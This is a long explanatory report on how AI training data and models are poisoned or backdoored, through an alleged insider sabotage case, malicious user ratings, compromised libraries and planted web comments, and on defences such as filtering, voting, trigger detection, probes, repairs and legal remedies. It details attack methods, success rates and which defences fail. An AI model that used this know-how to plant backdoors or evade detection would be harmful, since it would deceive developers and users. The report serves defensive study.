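Former colleagues published a long rebuttal within hours. Huxiu's *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫* (2026) summarises their allegations, which cover March to July 2024. The earliest alleged target was LlamaGen, an image generator that used fewer than 100 processors. A separate, ready-made language model converted text into the numerical descriptions that LlamaGen learned from. The colleagues say Tian added random noise to the language model's weights, then rescaled them so that their overall size looked normal. LlamaGen trained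 badly until its lead researcher downloaded a fresh copy of the language model's weights from the public repository Hugging Face.

The colleagues allege that from April Tian targeted Goku, a much larger video project. They say that Tian altered the training software on shared machines. The changes made the training go wrong while the logs showed normal values, and some took effect only rarely and at random. Runs that had lasted a day or two began to fail within two or three hours. Staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle worked in shifts to find the fault, and the colleagues say that Tian attended the meetings and adjusted the code to avoid their tests.

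On 30 July, somebody noticed altered code on one machine. The machine's login records showed that only its owner and Tian had used it, according to iFeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026).

Both sides have reasons to slant their accounts. ByteDance had its reputation to protect, and Tian was raising money for a new company. In their document, the colleagues urge investors to check Tian's record before they pay. iFeng looked into three people who signed it and found that two were joint first authors on the Goku paper, so they were in a position to know. The claim of five months of sabotage also predates the podcast, since it appears in *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*, which Tian's accusers published in 2024. But it remains one side's account. By mid-October 2026, Tian had not publicly answered the new technical allegations, according to Huxiu's *双面田柯宇*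 (2026).

The trial court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) for breach of contract and to forfeit three years of wages, but it rejected ByteDance's claim for 8 million yuan and its demand for an apology. Tian says the 500,000 yuan consists of those wages plus ByteDance's legal costs, so the two penalties may overlap. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026.

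Most of the alleged sabotage changed software, so it wouldn't be data poisoning even if every detail is true. The noisy weights are closer to data poisoning, because they corrupted what LlamaGen learned from. A rival could do either by recruiting an employee with the same access, though the employee might later reveal it.

### Ratings from ordinary accounts

Many chatbots let users mark an answer as good or bad, and some developers use these ratings in later training. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes how false ratings can do harm even though users can't write the model's answers. The attacker sends requests that make the model give either a true statement or a false one, with roughly equal chances, then marks the false one as good and the true one as bad. If the model never produced the false statement, there would be nothing to reward, and if it always did,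 the rating would teach it little.

The team simulated one malicious user among many honest ones. In the main experiments, they trained a model with 7 billion weights on 2,000 ratings, 200 of them malicious. They then asked the model questions that left out the manipulative request. Some questions offered two answers to choose from, and others offered none. The table shows how often the model gave the planted answer.

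| Planted content | Choice of two answers | Open-ended question |
|---|---|---|
| An invented animal is real | 51% to 65% (5% before) | No clear effect |
| False financial news | 81% (34% before) | No clear effect |
| Insecure program code | 53% | 60% |

The results for choosing between two answers are less alarming than they look. A model that guessed at random would pick the planted answer half the time, so 51% may mean only that the model no longer favoured the correct answer. People also seldom ask a chatbot to choose between two prepared answers. When the questions were open-ended, the model reverted to what it had learned before. Even when 5,000 of 10,000 ratings were malicious, it repeated the planted claim in only 16% of its open-ended answers.

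The insecure code is more worrying because the model wrote it when given ordinary programming tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest it's easier to make a model favour a habit it already has than to make it believe something new. General test scores barely moved in any of the experiments, so a developer that checked only those scores would have missed the attack.

In the test with financial news, 100 malicious ratings were enough for a statistically significant effect. When the team mixed them with 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. As with Souly and colleagues' planted documents, the number of malicious ratings mattered more than their share of the total, probably because honest ratings on other subjects don't correct the malicious ones.

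Those figures come from KTO, a training method that learns from separate good and bad ratings. With DPO, which learns from pairs of answers, the planted claim about the animal turned up in answers to only 11% of the two-choice questions and 5% of the open-ended ones. Hillel and colleagues call the effects comparable, but 11% is far below the 51% with KTO. They didn't test any commercial service, where the developer may discard suspicious ratings or not train on them directly.

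### Files from public repositories

Developers download ready-made datasets, models and software from repositories where almost anyone can upload. A recent attack through one such file reached a major data supplier. In *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, Nolan (2026) reports that a hacking group planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services. Programmers typically download it millions of times a day. The code was designed to steal login details, and was discovered and removed within hours.

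Mercor, which supplies training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, said it was one of thousands of companies affected. OpenAI had been relying more on Mercor as it moved away from Scale. Another group, Lapsus$, later claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI was investigating but had not paused its projects with Mercor.

Nolan reports a possible data theft and doesn't mention altered data. But someone who steals a supplier's login details may be able to change its files as well as copy them, and could then reach several competing developers through that one supplier. A poisoned dataset might also go unnoticed for much longer than LiteLLM's malicious code, because it doesn't have to steal anything or contact an outside server.

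A developer can record a hash of each downloaded file and check it before every use. This works better than it did for the image datasets described earlier, because a repository normally delivers a dataset or model exactly as its owner uploaded it. A matching hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since the developer recorded it, so someone still has to test the original. If the allegations about LlamaGen are right, comparing the team's copy of the weights with the public one would have exposed the noise at once.

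### Checks in order

Duplicate labelling should come first because it needs no cooperation from the suspected supplier. The developer sends some of the same items to a second supplier, tells neither supplier which items are duplicated, and counts how often their labels disagree. Suppose two suppliers usually disagree on 10% of items when both are honest. If one deliberately mislabels 5% of its items, the disagreement rate rises to about 14.5%, and 390 duplicated items would give an 80% chance of detecting the increase. At $100 a label, the duplicates would cost $39,000.

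A saboteur who mislabels only 0.1% of the items is much harder to catch this way, because the developer would have to duplicate about 870,000 items. But if all the bad labels concern one topic that makes up 1% of the data, a tenth of the labels on that topic are wrong, and duplicating about 100 items from it would be enough. Developers should therefore choose the duplicates topic by topic, starting with the subjects where a false answer would do most harm or benefit a competitor most. The suppliers also have to be independent, because two companies that hire the same contractors may return the same bad labels.

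Seeded test items, which are questions with known answers that the developer mixes into a batch, can reveal tampering even if both suppliers are compromised. If a supplier mislabels 1% of its work at random, 300 test items have a 95% chance of including at least one bad label, by the formula used earlier for false pages. Honest workers make mistakes too, so the developer should check which way the errors lean. Scattered errors suggest carelessness, but errors that all favour one brand need explaining. The items must look like the rest of the batch, and they become less useful if reused because workers may come to recognise them.

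The developer can require a second person to approve changes to training runs. Reviewing the project's own code would not have been enough at ByteDance, because the alleged changes were to software already installed on the machines. Each machine should compare the hashes of its software and data with an approved list before a run starts. Modification dates are not reliable enough for this check, since the colleagues say that Tian reset them. The developer should keep the access logs on a separate system that the people running the training can't edit.

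Approval slows research down, so it is better to require it only for changes to things that other people's work depends on, and to leave researchers free to change their own experiments. Requiring approval only for the largest runs would have exempted LlamaGen, where the damage allegedly came through a shared file. If a team begins to suspect sabotage, somebody outside it should read the logs before the team discusses its suspicions, in case the saboteur is present.

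The last check limits how much any one account can influence training. If a developer counts at most five ratings per account in each round of training, the 100 ratings that mattered in Hillel and colleagues' experiment would require 20 accounts. That would stop a lone prankster but not a company, given that Anthropic says one network of copiers ran more than 20,000 accounts. The limit should therefore apply to groups of accounts that share payment details or network addresses, or that keep rating the same unusual claim. Developers can also leave out ratings on any conversation in which the user supplied the wording of the answer, which would block Hillel and colleagues' method.

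## Filtering the data, testing the model and repairing it

Checks on suppliers and staff don't cover text from the open web, whose authors have no contract with the developer. The developer can filter that text before training, test the finished model for planted behaviour, and repair the model if contaminated text gets past the filter. Testing and repair depend heavily on records the developer has to start keeping before anything goes wrong.

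### Records to keep before training

Before each training run, a developer should store a fixed copy of the dataset, a hash of every file, and a log of the order in which the model reads the documents. At four characters per token, a 5-trillion-token training set takes up about 20 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. The hashes reveal any later change to the files, but not poison that was already in them.

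Each document also needs a provenance record with its web address, when the crawler fetched it, which supplier sold it (if any), and whether the public can add text to the page. An engineer who finds one poisoned document can then look up everything else from the same source.

Graf and colleagues suggest using these records to flag or downweight pages that accept comments without an account. Such pages made up less than 1% of the web pages they sampled, so a developer could leave them all out and lose little. An attacker could still open accounts on other sites, but that takes more work.

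The same team suggests separating comments from the article above them when extracting the text. The developer could then delete the comments or filter them by quality and age. A bad comment would no longer get through the filters just because the article above it was good. Of the pages with comments, 85% run on WordPress, so software that recognises WordPress comment sections would cover most of them. Deleting every comment would be a mistake on a programming forum, though, because the users' replies are the useful part.

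A developer can also compare copies of the same page from different crawls. If a ten-year-old article about tea suddenly gains three comments attacking one brand of kettle, those comments are worth checking. This doesn't work for new pages or pages the crawler has visited only once, and most new comments are harmless. Graf and colleagues proposed all three measures but didn't test them.

Another precaution is to cap the number of documents from any one source. The Chinese network of paid articles described earlier had 1,985 accounts and 466,357 articles. A cap of ten articles per account would leave at most 19,850, about 96% fewer. The cap would also remove work by honest, prolific writers. An agency could get round it by opening more accounts, so it works better when applied to each group of related accounts or websites. It would not stop an attacker who leaves one comment on each of several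 thousand unrelated sites.

Removing duplicates has a similar gap, since the same comment under different articles can get through.

### Rewriting the text

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested how this affects poison by planting four kinds of text in documents that had passed their filters. They then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

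| Planted text | Documents in which it survived |
|---|---|
| A trigger followed by random characters | 1.2% |
| A trigger followed by a word-for-word repeat of the question | 1.0% |
| A trigger attached to an unsafe answer | Trigger 6.7%, unsafe answer 70.0% |
| A claim that one brand is better than another | 65.3% |

Rewriting removes strange strings because they have no meaning to preserve, but a good paraphrase keeps the meaning of a false claim. Rewriting only partly solves the problem of unsafe answers. With the trigger removed, the model can't learn a secret backdoor from them, but it can still learn from the harmful text.

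Rewriting is expensive because a language model has to process the whole dataset. The model can also introduce its own mistakes, which will be hard to spot in fluent prose. Rewriting is a reasonable defence against the gibberish attack that needed 250 documents, but a weak one against a company that plants lies about a competitor.

### What a good filter achieves

Suppose a developer has one billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a filter that catches 95% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones.

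| | Poisoned | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 250 | About 1 billion |
| Flagged and removed | About 238 | About 10 million |
| Left in the training set | About 12 | About 990 million |

Twelve documents are far fewer than the 100 that failed to create a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments, so the filter would probably protect the model from that attack. An attacker who knew about the filter could plant 5,000 documents instead of 250, which by the earlier estimate would take about 126,000 web comments instead of 6,300.

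The developer loses 1% of its clean data, which should barely affect the model if the losses are spread evenly, but they may not be. If the dataset contains two million documents in Icelandic and the filter misclassifies Icelandic as spam, the developer could lose all of them and still see an overall loss of about 1%.

About one flagged document in 42,000 is poisoned. Reviewing all 10 million flagged documents at ten seconds each would take about 28,000 hours, or 14 years of full-time work for one person. A second filter with the same error rates would leave about 226 poisoned documents among 100,000 clean ones if its mistakes were unrelated to the first filter's, but filters trained on similar examples usually make related mistakes. A flag is therefore enough reason to leave a document out, but it is almost no evidence of an attack, let alone of who was behind it.

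Removing most of the poison doesn't always remove most of its effect. Before post-training, cutting the poison rate from 0.1% to 0.001% reduced the planted brand preference from 19 points to 11 in Graf and colleagues' largest model, and from 19 points to 3 in their smallest. After post-training, the preference in the largest model was only 2 to 3 points at either rate, so filtering would have made little difference to the finished assistant.

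### Poison that filters can't find

A 95% detection rate may also be optimistic. One common idea is to discard the examples that a model predicts least well, assuming that poison is unusual. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tested this on 10,000 fine-tuning examples, of which 1% taught the model to refuse certain requests. Discarding the hardest half of the data to predict removed 48% of the poison, about as much as random deletion would have removed. The paper suggests this was because the model had already learned in post-training to refuse requests, so further refusals weren't hard to predict.

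Studies of image data report similar problems. *SAGE* (2026) describes a comparison of five methods for selecting clean images, none of which was precise enough. Several did worse than random selection against at least one attack. Other methods compare new data with verified examples. They need from 100 verified images to a fifth of the dataset, and one became much less accurate with fewer. *SAGE* uses verified examples of both poisoned and clean data, and notes that investigations of past attacks produce both. Developers should therefore keep every document they confirm as poisoned, so that they can use it to train later filters.

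Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report the hardest case so far in *Phantom Transfer*. They used a model with a hidden liking for a person, country or religion to write short answers to ordinary questions, then removed every answer that visibly expressed the liking. Other models trained on the remaining answers still picked it up. One named Ronald Reagan as its favourite in 96% of tests and another in only 6%, while models trained on clean answers never did.

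Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defences on the data, such as having another model paraphrase every answer and giving a filter a full description of the attack, including its target. None reliably removed the poison. A developer who suspects this kind of attack would have to discard the whole dataset, which is possible only if provenance records show which examples came from it.

This is mainly a danger in post-training. In most of the tests, every example in the dataset was poisoned. The effect depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number, with 2,000 out of 5,000 working as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. Only someone who supplies a large part of the dataset could reach such a share.

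### Guarantees from voting

Filters give no guarantee, because an attacker may find text that they miss. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed a defence that doesn't try to recognise poison at all:

1. Divide the training data into separate slices, using a fixed rule that looks only at each item's own content. An attacker then can't move other people's data between slices.
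2. Train a separate model on each slice.
3. Put each question to all the models and give the most popular answer.

A planted item lands in one slice, so it can change at most one model's vote. If the leading answer has v<sub>1</sub> votes and the runner-up has v<sub>2</sub>, the number of planted items that can't change the result is

(v<sub>1</sub> − v<sub>2</sub>) ÷ 2, rounded down

The margin is divided by two because each switched vote takes one from the leader and gives one to the runner-up. With 600 votes against 300, 150 planted items could at most produce a tie at 450 each. The answer is therefore safe against 150 planted items if ties go to the leader, or 149 if they go to the runner-up.

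Changing an existing document counts as two changes, because it removes the old version from one slice and may add the new version to another. An attacker who adds comments to pages already in the dataset could therefore overturn a vote of 600 to 300 by changing about 75 pages. The guarantee still holds whatever the planted text contains, even if the attacker knows exactly how the system works.

This method reduces accuracy because each model learns from a small part of the data. Levine and Feizi measured the loss on two sets of small images. The last column shows how many changes the system could withstand and still guarantee a correct answer on half the test images.

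| Images | Slices | Accuracy of a single model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Photographs | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Photographs | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |

Digits are easy enough to learn from a few dozen examples, but photographs are harder and language is harder still. With photographs, increasing the number of slices from 50 to 250 made the system both less accurate and less secure.

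The guarantee covers at most half as many planted documents as there are models, so withstanding 250 would take at least 500 models, all giving the same answer. Training them need not take 500 times as much computing power as training one, because each would be trained on only a 500th of the text. But with a 5-trillion-token training set, each model would get 10 billion tokens, about a fifth of what Graf and colleagues used for a model with 1.3 billion weights. To give each one as much text as a leading model gets, the developer would need 500 times as much text and computing power. The developer would also have to run all 500 models to generate each word of an answer.

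Voting would also suppress rare knowledge. If only 20 documents mention a true fact, at most 20 models train on it, and the other 480 can outvote them. Voting can't distinguish a little-known truth from a planted falsehood, because both appear in only a few documents.

Voting is more practical in post-training, where the datasets are small. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) adapts voting to models that write text. This is harder than labelling images, because changing one word affects every word after it. The paper distinguishes stability (poison can't change the answer at all) from validity (poison can't produce a particular harmful answer).

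Validity is easier to guarantee. Suppose an assistant is about to pay an invoice, with 600 votes for the right account, 300 for a second account and 10 for the attacker's. Switching 151 votes from the right account to the second would put the second ahead. The attacker would have to switch 296 votes from the right account to put its own ahead, with 306 votes to 304.

Ghitu and Wicker could guarantee the validity of some commands from an AI agent even if an attacker had changed up to 0.5% of the dataset. In tests with real backdoors, having several models vote cut the attack's success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. Voting also slows the answers, which they describe as an unsolved problem. Fine-tuning only part of each model makes the answers faster but weakens the guarantee. The guarantee also doesn't cover poisoned pretraining data. If all the voting models start as copies of one pretrained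 model, a backdoor in that model could change every vote.

### Searching a finished model for triggers

The largest test of backdoor detection so far was TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, launched in 2019. Research teams wrote detectors, and testers ran them on clean and poisoned models that the teams couldn't see. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results.

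The teams settled on two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights without running the model. It is fast but much less effective on large models, where a backdoor changes only a tiny part of the model. Trigger inversion searches for an input or output that behaves like part of a backdoor. It needs far more computing power but was probably the more successful approach.

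One trigger-inversion program, BAIT, looks for the planted output instead of the trigger. It tries each word in the model's vocabulary as the first word of that output and checks whether the model continues with unusual certainty. This works because a model trained to produce one fixed sentence tends to complete it when given the beginning. BAIT scored an average of 0.98 on 125 language models, compared with 0.61 for older methods. The score is the chance that a detector rates a random poisoned model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In TrojAI's own language-model round, BAIT scored 1.00.

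That round was easier than real life because it included only backdoors with a fixed trigger and a fixed output that worked more than 95% of the time. The testers later tried the four detectors that had earned perfect scores on 12 models whose backdoors worked less often. Results varied widely, and the worst was little better than guessing. An attacker may be content with an unreliable backdoor if millions of people use the model. Reese and colleagues also found that detectors built for one kind of model often failed on another, and they call large language models an unsolved security problem.

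Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that makes use of three weaknesses in backdoors:

- The trigger dominates the model's attention, the mechanism that decides which earlier words influence the next one. The rest of the request hardly matters, and the output becomes much more predictable.
- Poisoned models tend to memorise their poison. When given only the markers that normally open a conversation, they may reproduce pieces of it, including the trigger.
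- Part of a trigger, or a garbled version, often works too.

The scanner collects memorised text from the model, breaks it into short strings, and ranks them by how much they behave like triggers. It works without prior knowledge of what the backdoor does. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 models poisoned to produce a fixed output and flagged none of 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the false alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights.

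The scanner did less well on backdoors that make a model write insecure code, because the code differs each time. It found a working trigger in most of the six models tested. It also needs the model's weights, so customers can't use it on a model they can reach only through a company's service.

Investigators don't have to guess the exact trigger phrase, because triggers are imprecise. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words could also set off the backdoors it tested, and that the position of the words in the request made little difference. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method for finding the general subject of a trigger. On a model whose backdoor responded to a code word for deployment, the method ranked a group of phrases about deployment first, although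 none of them set off the backdoor. For a backdoor that responded to lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, it found requests to play an old-fashioned character. An investigator could then test many phrases on those subjects.

Some triggers are ordinary details. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) gives the example of a model that starts to misbehave when its instructions mention a certain year. A search for odd strings would be unlikely to find that trigger.

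### Catching a backdoor as it fires

Developers can also watch the model's internal activity while people use it. A probe is a simple classifier that reads this activity and estimates whether the model is about to misbehave. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which probes scored over 0.99 at detecting backdoor behaviour, on the same scale as BAIT. The researchers trained the probes without examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour.

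The TrojAI testers got more mixed results with probes trained on examples of known triggers. The probes scored 0.998 when the model had learned to produce the planted output immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when the output could come anywhere later in the text. These scores come from 40 models built for research, so they are weak evidence of how well the probes would work on a commercial assistant.

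A probe can detect a backdoor only when somebody uses the trigger, so it is useful as an alarm on a deployed model, where it could stop an agent from running a malicious command. It can't be used to show before release that a model has no backdoor.

### Comparing with a trusted model

Another test is to ask a suspect model and a trusted one the same questions and compare their answers. The trusted model might be an earlier version, or a smaller model trained only on licensed books and checked articles. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) measured how far a model's answers differed in meaning from a safe baseline, and also asked it questions with known answers. It reports 92.5% accuracy and no false alarms on a model built to demonstrate backdoors.

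This comparison is suited to finding planted beliefs and brand preferences, which have no secret trigger and so show up in answers to ordinary questions. It won't find a backdoor unless one of the questions contains the trigger. Two uncontaminated models will also differ in many of their answers, so the developer should look for differences that consistently help or harm the same company. In audits by Draganov and colleagues, one model questioned another about its loyalties. The audits sometimes detected the hidden preference, but did worse when it appeared only after a password.

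### Tracing the behaviour to its source

Once a developer has found a bad behaviour, they can search the stored dataset for the documents that may have caused it. If the model repeats a false claim about a kettle, engineers can search for the brand name and the claim, then sort the matching documents by date, site and author. For a backdoor, they can search for any fragments of poisoned data that the model reproduces, which the Microsoft scanner already extracts.

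Searching for words misses paraphrases and translations, and would have been useless against the hidden liking in *Phantom Transfer*. A slower method is to estimate how much each document contributes to the bad answer. Engineers train a copy of the model very slightly on one document and measure

influence = log P(bad answer after the training step) − log P(bad answer before it)

A positive influence means that training on the document makes the bad answer more likely. If a document raises the chance of the bad answer from 2% to 2.2%, its influence is about 0.095. If the chance stays at 2%, its influence is zero. Calculating this for billions of documents would cost at least as much as training the model again, so engineers would normally search first and test only the documents they find.

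Influence is an estimate for the finished model and doesn't prove that the document caused the behaviour in the original training run. For stronger evidence, the developer can train two small models, one with the suspect documents and one without. If only the first shows the behaviour, the documents are enough to cause it. If both show it, the search has probably missed more poison, or the behaviour has another cause. However, a small model may behave differently from the large one, as the brand experiments showed.

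A developer can use saved versions of the model to find when an unwanted behaviour first appeared. If it has kept 1,000 versions from one training run, it can test the middle one, discard the half that can't contain the change, and repeat. Ten tests are enough, and the developer can then check the log of the data order to see which documents the model was trained on just before the change.

However, the date a backdoor starts working can mislead investigators. Hu and colleagues planted an agent backdoor during pretraining, but it seldom worked before fine-tuning. An investigator who looked only at when it began to work would wrongly blame the fine-tuning data.

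### What each repair leaves behind

Further training on clean data is the cheapest repair, but its results vary widely. It removed nearly all of the brand preference from Graf and colleagues' larger models, but did little to remove the more effective of Hu and colleagues' agent backdoors. Microsoft cites research by Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports better results from a method that disturbs the model's internal activity to provoke bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite the disturbance. The method doesn't require knowing the trigger, but the improvement has been shown only in the models the researchers tested.

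Backdoors are easier to remove when the trigger is known. One TrojAI team reconstructed triggers in older text-processing models and used them to train the backdoors away, which cut the attack's success rate from 98.7% to 5.8%. Another team's method, SEAM, retrains a model on random labels until it forgets both the backdoor and its normal task, then reteaches the task from a small clean sample. That can work for a program that sorts film reviews, but a general assistant would have far more to relearn.

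Removing parts of the model can do harm of its own. TrojAI scored repairs with a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = share of the attack's success removed × share of normal performance kept

For models that never had a backdoor, all that matters is how well a repair preserves normal performance. In a test on image classifiers, simply removing weights left attacks working 24% of the time and scored 0.52 for fidelity. It also reduced accuracy on clean models to 51%, so a developer who used it on a healthy model could do more damage than many attackers would. A more complex method, which corrected the model's internal activity for each image, left attacks working 7% of the time and kept accuracy on clean models at 98%.

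Developers can also easily remove the wrong part of a model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German when their input contained a trigger. It identified internal features, or patterns of activity, that detected the trigger almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the model's output. Switching off certain other features did suppress the language change. Developers should therefore judge a repair by the model's answers rather than assume that deleting the apparent trigger detector has fixed the problem.

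| Repair | What it costs | What may survive |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on clean data | Days of computing | Many backdoors, and traces of planted beliefs |
| Removing a known behaviour | Expert work, and some loss of ability | Variants of the trigger, or a second backdoor |
| Returning to an earlier version | Every improvement made since | Poison older than that version |
| Retraining from scratch | The full cost of training | Poison that nobody has found in the data |

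Returning to an earlier version of the model is the fastest repair if the poison arrived recently. A poisoned set of user ratings can't have affected a version that predates it. Returning to an earlier version is much less useful if the poison was in the pretraining data, since a company may build several releases on one pretrained model.

Retraining is the most thorough repair. Retraining the 32-billion-weight version of Olmo 3 would take up to 1.2 million processor-hours, or about $2.3 million at an assumed $2 an hour. The leading companies' models would cost far more. Retraining on the same data would bring the poison back, so the developer first has to trace its source and remove all the poisoned data. According to Reese and colleagues, nobody can yet be certain of removing a backdoor completely without damaging the model.

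### When an attack is suspected

Suppose that customers report that a coding assistant leaves out the password check whenever they mention a certain software library. The developer could take these steps:

1. Save the evidence. Engineers should record the exact requests and answers, the version of the model, and any pages it retrieved. They should also stop any automatic deletion of training data and logs.
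2. Repeat the requests with web search switched off. If the password check returns, a retrieved page is the likely cause. The developer can then block that page, keep it out of future training data, and go no further with the model.
3. Limit the harm before looking for the cause. The developer can send requests about the library to an older version that passes the test, or add a check that rejects code without a password. It should warn customers who may already be using the faulty code.
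4. Find out how far the problem extends. Engineers should try other spellings of the library's name, similar libraries and other programming languages, and run the same tests on earlier versions and on a trusted model.
5. Trace the behaviour to its source, using the stored data and provenance records. If tampering by staff is possible, somebody outside the team should do this.
6. Choose a repair to suit the danger. A slight brand preference can probably wait for the next scheduled training run, but a backdoor that runs commands on customers' machines justifies withdrawing the model.
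7. Test the repaired model with the original requests and their variants, after every later stage of training. These tests should stay in use for future models, because the poisoned pages may still be online.

The developer can take all of these steps without knowing whether anyone acted deliberately, and can leave that question until customers are safe. Often, nobody will have done so. TrojAI's testers found that clean models develop what they call "natural" trojans by learning false shortcuts from honest data. For example, a model that has seen cows mostly on grass may come to rely on the grass to recognise them. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut just like a planted backdoor, and a detector may flag both.

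In the coding example, engineers might find 300 tutorials that use the library without a password check. If the library's official guide left out the check to keep the first example short, and other writers copied the guide over several years, the assistant is reproducing a common mistake. Sabotage is more likely if the official guide includes the check and the tutorials without it came from 40 new accounts within a fortnight.

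A developer can combine such signs by multiplying odds. If one in 50 faults of this kind is deliberate, the odds of sabotage start at 1 to 49. If a burst of posts from new accounts is 20 times as likely in an attack as in an accident, the odds rise to 20 to 49, or a 29% chance. If the posts also omit the same line, which is ten times as likely in an attack, the odds rise to 200 to 49, or a chance of about 80%. The second step is valid only if the two signs are independent. A popular video course that left out the line could explain both, since hundreds of students might open accounts and post their homework in the same two weeks.

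Even strong evidence of sabotage wouldn't show that a competitor was responsible. The 40 accounts could belong to a rival AI company, a criminal who wants to break into customers' systems, or a security researcher running a careless test. The forum may have the network addresses and payment details that would narrow this down, but the developer usually has no right to see them.

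## Using law and institutions against contamination

A court can order a forum to hand over its records if the developer has a legal claim. Whether it has one depends largely on what was planted. In the earlier example, a kettle maker paid for 400 comments saying that a competitor's kettles leak, and the competitor could choose between several claims. An AI company that posts wrong programming answers to spoil a rival's coding assistant may cost the rival far more money, but no established legal claim clearly covers this.

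### Damage to a computer that fetched the page

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally damage a computer without authorisation by knowingly sending a program, code or information. Damage includes any "impairment to the integrity or availability" of data, a program or a system. The victim can also sue if it loses at least $5,000 in a year. Retraining would cost far more; the earlier estimate for Olmo 3 was $2.3 million.

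The developer of the coding assistant would argue that a model trained to write bad code is a program with impaired integrity. The poster would reply that it only put text on a public website, that the developer's crawler fetched the text and its filters kept it, and that every computer worked as its owner intended.

That reply is strong but incomplete. Hiding malware in a web page is a crime, even though the malware too is sent only to computers that request it. But malware runs commands that its author chose, whereas a model only learns from a wrong answer, which would have misled a human programmer in the same way.

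Older cases support both sides. In Pulte Homes v. Laborers' International Union (2011), a US appeals court held that a union could have damaged a company's systems by organising a flood of calls and emails, even though anyone was free to contact the company. In Intel v. Hamidi (2003), a trespass case, California's highest court found that a former employee's critical emails to thousands of staff had not harmed Intel's computers, and that Intel's objection to their content was not enough. The US Supreme Court's decision in Van Buren v. United States (2021) also helps the poster, because it describes damage under the Act as technological harm, such as corrupted files.

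The wording of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 fits poisoning better. Under section 3, a person commits an offence if they do something in relation to a computer that they know is unauthorised, and they intend to impair a program or the reliability of data or are reckless about doing so. In DPP v Lennon (2006), Lennon, a teenager, had sent about five million emails to a former employer. The High Court ruled that a company which accepts email does not consent to messages sent to disrupt its system. A prosecutor could argue that a developer which crawls the web doesn't consent to pages written to spoil its model. However, Lennon sent the emails to the company's server, whereas a developer's crawler fetches the pages itself. The Act creates only criminal offences, so the developer would have to persuade the police to act and couldn't claim damages under it.

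No reported decision in either country appears to have applied these laws to poisoned web text. The laws fit sabotage by insiders much better. An employee who adds noise to a model's weights has altered files on the company's machines without permission, even if the employee was entitled to log in.

### False claims about a competitor's product

The US Lanham Act lets a business sue over a false or misleading statement of fact about goods or services if the statement was made in commercial advertising and is likely to deceive buyers and affect what they buy. Under Lexmark v. Static Control (2014), the claimant must also show that the deception harmed its sales or reputation. The paid comments about leaking kettles fit these criteria well. The kettle maker's best defence would be that the comments are true, or that the agency invented them without instructions.

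The injured seller can sue without mentioning AI, because the comments mislead people who read them on cooking sites. The seller can also treat the assistant's answers as extra harm.

A close precedent is Vitamins Online v. Heartwise (2023), about two sellers of food supplements on Amazon. Heartwise gave away products in return for reviews and had its employees vote on which reviews were helpful, which changed which reviews shoppers saw first. A US appeals court upheld an award of about $9.5 million of Heartwise's profits. Vitamins Online didn't have to trace particular lost customers, because the court presumed harm in a market with only two significant sellers. In the payoff test, this is also the kind of market where the attacker gains most of what the victim loses.

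The wrong programming answers fall outside the Act. An incorrect explanation of how to sort a list is false, but it is not a claim about anyone's product.

Trade libel covers false statements that damage a business, whether or not they are advertising. In most US states, the claimant must prove that the statement was false, that the publisher knew it was false or didn't care whether it was, and that the statement caused a specific financial loss. The last requirement often defeats the claim, because a seller can rarely name the customers it lost.

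English law has a similar claim, malicious falsehood, which is easier to establish. If a written statement was likely to cause financial loss, the seller can win without proving that it lost any money. But in George v Cannell (2024), the UK Supreme Court held that a claimant who lost nothing gets only nominal damages. German law favours the claimant even more, since a business that disparages a competitor's goods normally has to prove that its factual claims are true.

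Trade libel is harder to establish when a page is shown only to crawlers. The claim requires publication to someone other than the claimant, which has always meant a person, and here the first person to see the accusation reads it in an assistant's answer. The claimant could argue that the page's owner intended the assistant to pass it on, but no court appears to have decided whether that is enough.

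### Rules against fake reviews

Since October 2024, a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule has banned businesses from writing or selling reviews attributed to people who don't exist or never used the product. It also bans paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative, so it applies to both the agency and its client. The penalty for each violation can exceed $50,000. If the rule covered all 400 kettle comments, the maximum penalty would exceed $20 million.

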